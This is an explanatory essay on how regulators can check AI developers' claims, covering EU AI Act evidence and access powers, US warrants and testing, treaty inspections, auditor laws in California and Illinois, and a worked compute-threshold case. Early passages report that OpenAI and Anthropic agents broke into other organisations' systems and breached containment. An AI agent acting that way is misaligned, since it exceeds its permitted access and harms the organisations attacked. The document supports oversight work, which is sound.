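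Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request, then fine the company if it ignores that one too. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not mention training compute when she described the topics to Euractiv.

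In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. The scientific panel contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, state whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since. Asking for every case is sensible because Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts.

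By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission might answer that the failure was in risk assessment, which developers of the most advanced models must carry out. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although nobody intended these tests to reach real targets. It is a weaker defence where the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, than where they ran on the research model. If the companies' lawyers are right, the Commission will have the least power over unreleased models, which outsiders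 also cannot test.

Any fine is probably a long way off. The Commission opened its first case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. Christoph argues that those early cases nevertheless changed how platforms behaved, because companies saw that the Commission would use its powers.

### Testing the model

Officials in the United States can buy access to a public model as any customer would. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), a plainclothes detective bought magazines from an adult bookshop, and the Supreme Court held that the purchase was neither a search nor a seizure. The same principle should apply to a subscription bought under an assumed name, which would make it harder for a company to recognise its testers. Officials cannot use this method to test models that are not on sale.

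For those, the federal government relies on agreement. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, as Lawfare explains in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In early November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose details of the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the tests cover or what happens when a model does badly.

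The EU can require access to AI models. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the developer's answers are insufficient to establish it. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can appoint independent experts, and the Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

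Investigators could not answer many of their questions from source code alone. An expert could read a safety filter's code, but would also need the settings and server records to know whether the filter was on. To check that the company serves the model it tested, the expert would need the weights or a reliable hash of them. The law firm CMS reports that the draft detailed rules also mentioned access to model weights and hosting infrastructure. The final regulation, which sets out the technical means of access and the selection of experts, took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

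Developers have good reason to worry about handing over weights, since a copy on a government computer gives spies another place to steal them from. Evaluators could work on the developer's machines instead, but the developer would then control the environment. A secure enclave like those OpenMined has tested might protect both sides better.

Staffing may limit these evaluations more than the law does. Pisonero Hernández, of the news service Agence Europe, reported in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

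A separate EU law on product safety, Regulation 2019/1020, gives officials some powers that Article 92 lacks. National market surveillance authorities may buy a product under a cover identity, inspect it and reverse-engineer it to obtain evidence. Orrick (2024) explains that these authorities will carry out most investigations of AI systems, the finished products that contain models. When the same company makes both the model and the product, as with ChatGPT, the AI Office is responsible. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 gave it the powers of a market surveillance authority in these cases.

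Covert purchase suits AI products well because an official could subscribe to a chatbot from several countries under different names and compare the safeguards. Reverse engineering is better suited to devices, such as a delivery robot, because nobody can take apart a model that runs on the company's servers. These powers will have limited use for a while because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which cover AI that ranks emergency patients, until 2 December 2027. However, an agency could now test a product like Grok for breaches of the ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, which has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

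### Entering the data centre

Three Supreme Court cases largely determine how a US agency could inspect a data centre whose owner objects. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Court upheld an Idaho business owner's refusal to admit a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant, but it also made such warrants easy to get. Officials need no evidence that a particular business has broken the law if they can show a judge that they chose it under a neutral plan. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

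*New York v. Burger* (1987) allows inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries. Police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search because the state had a substantial interest in preventing car theft, surprise visits were necessary, and the law limited when, where and what officers could inspect.

AI companies are unlikely to fall under the exception for closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, although governments have regulated innkeepers for centuries. By five votes to four, the Court struck down a city law that made it a crime for a hotel to refuse to show police its guest register on the spot, because the hotel had no chance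 to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first.

A US law on data-centre inspections should therefore provide for warrants. It could direct an agency to pick sites at random from a list of all data centres above 50 megawatts, and to make extra visits where satellite images or sales records conflict with a declaration. Inspectors would bring the warrant and count the chips that day. If they also demanded a year of logs, the operator could ask a judge to review the demand. The law could require the operator to preserve the logs from the moment the inspectors arrive, so that it can't delete them in the meantime. The *Patel* majority similarly noted that an officer who suspected tampering could guard the register until the hearing.

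The operator might also object that inspectors are a security risk, especially in a building that serves several customers or the armed forces. A judge can limit the warrant to what the inspection requires. Counting chips and checking seals gives inspectors no access to anyone's data, but recomputation is more intrusive and would need stricter terms.

European officials have wide inspection powers under EU laws related to the AI Act. Under Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, the Commission can enter a very large platform's premises, copy its records, seal rooms and demand explanations of its algorithms. It needs a national court's approval where national law requires it. Regulation 2019/1020 lets national authorities make unannounced visits to companies that sell products. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models gives the Commission no equivalent right to enter a developer's offices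 or data centres.

A right of entry does not guarantee cooperation. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports that the European Commission has accused the online retailer Temu of failing to cooperate with an unannounced inspection in Ireland in December 2025, carried out under EU rules on foreign subsidies. The Commission also alleges that Temu did not comply with several requests for information about its IT systems and business records. These findings are preliminary, and Temu may still refute them.

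A European right of entry would not help with many of the largest models, because developers trained them in the United States, where the Commission can't send inspectors without American consent. The Commission can demand records and remote access as a condition of doing business in the EU. Its best substitute for a visit may be a report from an American agency or from an inspector whom both sides accept.

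### Taking a model off the market

The United States has no statute for suspending an unsafe AI model, but on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to an analysis in Lawfare, this amounts to a licensing system in practice, despite the disclaimer in the executive order.

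These events probably make it easier for officials to get evidence, since a developer that has seen a competitor's models withdrawn will hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" test. But export law exists to protect national security and foreign policy, and Congress exempted decisions under it from most ordinary court review, so a company has little opportunity to make officials show the evidence they acted on. State attorneys general have to persuade a judge before they can stop a company's conduct, which is slower but forces them to produce the evidence.

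Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Christoph points out that the Commission can also make a developer's promises legally binding and close the case, as it does in competition law. Those promises could include the access that the Commission has no right to demand, such as letting inspectors into the developer's data centres twice a year.

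The requirement for an evaluation could be a problem in an emergency. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can order interim measures when there is a risk of serious harm to users, but the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has no similar clause. A company that withdraws a model from sale can also still use it internally. Suspending sales of OpenAI's research model would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model was never on sale.

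### Inspections between states

A government can't subpoena another government, so verification between states depends on what they have agreed in a treaty. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 Uppsala University study by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked the vehicles that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors who watch only the exits learn little about the work inside, and a network tap at the edge of a data centre has the same limitation.

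Treaties among many states used inspectors from an international body 47% of the time, about ten times the rate in two-party treaties. These bodies also made eight to nine times as much use of remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty among many states would need its own inspectorate. The historical pattern supports this less well if the treaty is mainly a bargain between the United States and China, which might prefer to inspect each other.

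States also watch one another with satellites and other intelligence tools, which arms control treaties call "national technical means". In the Uppsala data, all ten clauses against interfering with these tools, and all seven bans on concealment, come from two-party treaties. Similar clauses in an AI treaty could prohibit states from building data centres underground or disguising their cooling equipment. These clauses would cost little and require no visits.

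Some treaties let a state that suspects another of cheating demand a visit to a site there, known as a challenge inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice. It cannot refuse outright, but it can restrict access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The treaty's governing council can vote by a three-quarters majority to stop an abusive request. States have been able to request these inspections since 1997, but none is known to have done so.

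One reason is that the state asking for the inspection has to make a public accusation. It may have to reveal how its intelligence services found the site, it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing, and the accused state can demand an inspection in return. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states do not request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator.

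Under one proposal, inspections could begin without anyone making an accusation. A global network would monitor electricity grids, chip exports and patterns in cloud use, along with data that operators volunteer. An unusual amount of computing would automatically trigger an inspection. Inspectors would also make routine visits to the most important sites, and states could still request other inspections.

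The proposal is an outline that leaves calibrating the triggers to later work, which will be difficult. If the network checked 1,000 data centres every week and wrongly flagged one reading in 1,000, this would lead to 52 needless inspections a year. Raising the trigger level would reduce that number, but more violations would go undetected.

A state can still refuse an inspection that is triggered automatically. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency requested a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, where its own measurements and American satellite images suggested undeclared nuclear work. Because the agency made the request, no state had to make a formal accusation. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI treaty could penalize refusal, for example by automatically halting exports of advanced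 chips to the country. That would be a serious threat to most states, but much less of one to a state that makes its own chips.

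## Dividing the work among agencies, auditors and NGOs

An agency with the legal power to demand evidence gains little from it without staff who can interpret it, and the auditors and NGOs with those skills usually have no power to demand evidence. The table matches each kind of claim to the body best placed to check it.

| Claim | Best placed to gather evidence | Who can compel it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
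| Site capacity | Research groups and NGOs, from images and permits | Energy authorities in the EU; in the US, a court could issue a warrant | Records from chip sellers and lenders |
| A model's compute | Auditors, from training logs and cloud bills | European Commission; US state attorneys general | An outside estimate with a stated range |
| Model served | NGOs and government institutes, through ordinary accounts | The EU's AI Office; no US agency by statute | Complaints from customers |
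| Internal use | Evaluators working inside the company | State attorneys general; the Commission, though lawyers dispute this | Protected reports from employees |
| End use | The user's own regulator, such as a hospital inspector | The same regulator, or a court for private conversations | Tenders, cloud bills and journalists' sources |

Anyone can count the cooling units on a company's roof without access to its confidential information, and one good database of sites can serve every agency. Krawec (2026) would extend this approach in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. The IAEA's database collects news reports, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each entry. Krawec thinks an independent research organisation could build a public version for AI without any state's or developer's consent. Krawec considers hardware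 inventories much less feasible, because a central authority would have to demand them. That is a serious obstacle between countries, but a single country could require inventories by law.

The best evidence of a model's compute consists of trade secrets, so it should go to people who face penalties for leaking it. They also need the skill to tell one wasteful training run from two efficient ones. An auditor can meet both conditions but cannot force a cloud provider to hand over its invoices, so the agency should get them and pass them to the auditor.

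Testing which model a company serves is cheap, and it works best when the company does not recognise the tester, so several small organisations are better suited to it than one government office whose accounts the company knows. Evaluators who check internal use need the company's permission to be inside it, which gives them a reason to be lenient, so employees should also be able to report directly to the agency. Sector inspectors should check end use, because it is easier to teach a hospital inspector about AI than to teach an AI agency how hospitals run their waiting lists.

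### The audits now being arranged

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell audits of the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law.

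Neither law requires any company to hire an auditor, but Illinois does. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, large frontier developers must retain one every year starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September is a promise rather than a law, though President Trump called it morally binding. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee.

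| | California | Illinois | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies have an audit? | No | Yes, every year | By promise only |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | The company | The company |
| Who pays? | Normally the company | The company, as the client | The company, as the client |
| What may the auditor see? | Whatever the company agrees to show | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | Whatever the contract allows |
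| May the auditor gather evidence elsewhere? | Yes, but with no power to demand it | Yes, but with no power to demand it | Not specified |
| Who receives the report? | The company | The state, with a redacted version for the public | The board committee |

The Illinois law gives auditors by far the strongest right of access. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from developers' own documents to independent verification. But the unredacted files that auditors can see are still developer records. The audit also checks whether the company followed the law's rules on safety frameworks, so an auditor could approve everything without measuring a model's compute or testing the version on sale.

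The state's attorney general and emergency management agency do at least receive the report, and the public gets a redacted version within 30 days, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

In California, the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone but the company. The report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, which an investigator would want to know about. An agency would have to ask for the report, but auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years.

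*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies in the accord agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. The auditors' task is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor is to assess whether the company's controls work, but the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the job as monitoring "model safety". An auditor could assess controls by reviewing procedures, but monitoring model safety would require continuing tests of the models.

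Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain business if companies had to use them. But the accord does leave these points undefined, so two signatories could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

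### Who should choose and pay

California's independence rules are more specific. Registered auditors may not check their own work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgement. An auditor may not assign staff who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months, and nobody working on the audit may negotiate for a job there. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped that rule. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the independence rules.

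Under SB 813, the company may pay its assessor a market rate, provided the fee does not depend on the result. This prevents the company from offering more for a favorable assessment, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to please the client. Avoiding fees does not by itself remove that incentive, as METR's reliance on OpenAI credits showed.

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, describe an experiment in which a randomly chosen group of plants had their auditors assigned at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary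 auditors to report falsely that a plant was within the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

Financial auditing is a less encouraging example of private auditors under public supervision. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work, including consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect audit firms, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in about 46% of the audits reviewed. Inspectors pick riskier audits,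 so the overall rate is probably lower, but supervision had not made the auditors reliable.

Public inspectors avoid this conflict because the companies are not their clients. They can also use legal powers and see evidence from several companies at once. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with mandatory tests by qualified third parties, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). But the FAA's history also shows the danger of relying too heavily on the industry's own experts. The agency let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would also be tempted to rely on developers' staff, because developers pay their engineers far more than a government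 can.

A mixed system could use the skills of private auditors without letting developers choose who audits them. The agency would assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a levy on all large developers. Its own staff would repeat a randomly chosen part of each audit and compare the results with satellite estimates, sales records and NGO reports. As Krawec describes, the IAEA similarly compares what states declare with what its inspectors find and with information from other sources.

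Parts of this system already have support in an Anthropic framework quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, which suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators. The framework would also keep evaluators from disclosing proprietary details such as a model's cost or size. That is reasonable for published reports, but a law would need an exception for reports to the regulator. Without one, an evaluator who found an undeclared model above the compute threshold might be unable to report it.

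The committee also describes a draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Under the bill, a federal centre would license auditors, receive their findings and refer suspected breaches to the Attorney General. Developers would have to give auditors access to staff as well as records. The bill would still let developers choose their own auditors, which the Gujarat experiment suggests is worth changing.

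### Fragmented standards

Companies object that each state may create its own audit. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California bills because national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws.

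The complaint is partly justified. From 2029, a developer might need one report in the form that Illinois requires and another from an auditor registered in California. Different rules on what counts as training compute would be worse than duplicate paperwork. But most of the evidence, such as chip counts and training logs, would be the same in both states. SB 813 also requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to limit duplication, for example by accepting audits already done for similar rules.

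Industry groups have also argued that the profession is not ready. In a letter opposing an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and other groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and asked for certification and clear standards. When legislators proposed a commission to write such standards, the Chamber opposed the bill unless they amended it. It argued, fairly, that seven commissioners could not know enough about every use of AI, and the final law has no commission.

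The largest developers have been less hostile. OpenAI backed both California laws while asking Congress for national requirements, and the Assembly committee notes that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. National rules would suit them because one audit costs less than several. But waiting for Congress would leave only the accord's voluntary audits.

### One suspected breach, from report to decision

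A hypothetical developer in California has $800 million in annual revenue. It says its only large model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, so it has not published the safety framework that SB 53 requires from large developers whose models exceed 10^26 operations. In December 2026 an NGO publishes satellite images of a Texas data centre that the developer rents. The NGO estimates that the site holds 30,000 H100-equivalents, and a former employee says the developer used all of them for 90 days to train the model.

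The complaint goes to California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53. An official asks the NGO for its original images and calculations, buys a recent image and interviews the former employee separately. At 35% utilisation, the run would have taken about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. If such estimates are within a factor of 2 of the true value 80% of the time, there is an 81% chance that the model passed the threshold. On the illustrative scale used earlier, that probability justifies demanding records or inspecting the site, but not imposing a penalty. Nothing in current law prevents the office from carrying out this assessment, though it may need to hire someone who can do the estimate.

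The attorney general then subpoenas the developer's training logs and the cloud provider's usage records. The case would probably stall here. The company might answer slowly or claim that it deleted the logs. The cloud provider is outside California, and the law protects its detailed usage records. If the developer sells the model in Europe, the European Commission could at least demand the developer's own compute records.

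Mandatory audits would not fill the gap, because a company that considers itself below the law's threshold has no reason to hire an auditor. They are better at catching companies that break their safety commitments than companies that say they have none.

Even if the developer eventually produces invoices confirming the 30,000 chips and the 90 days, the attorney general still needs technical evidence of how heavily the chips were used. A tester can buy access to the model but cannot tell from its answers how much compute went into training it. Inspectors could re-run parts of the training if the developer had kept intermediate copies of the model, which no California law required it to do.

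Federal testers could not easily help because this developer has no agreement with the US government to test its models before release, and the wider federal framework is voluntary too. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have made such agreements, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Without the developer's consent, the attorney general would probably have to sue for a court order granting access.

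The decision would then depend on the chips' utilisation. If it was 35%, the model is well above the threshold and the developer broke the law by not publishing a framework. If it was 20%, the total falls to 9.2 × 10^25 operations and the developer was exempt. A civil court normally decides only which account is more likely, so the attorney general might win with expert evidence that 35% is typical. The developer's lawyers would reply that this run was unusually inefficient, and if the logs are gone, nobody could prove them wrong. California could avoid this deadlock by requiring developers to keep their training logs if they own or rent enough chips to pass the threshold, even if they think they stayed below it.
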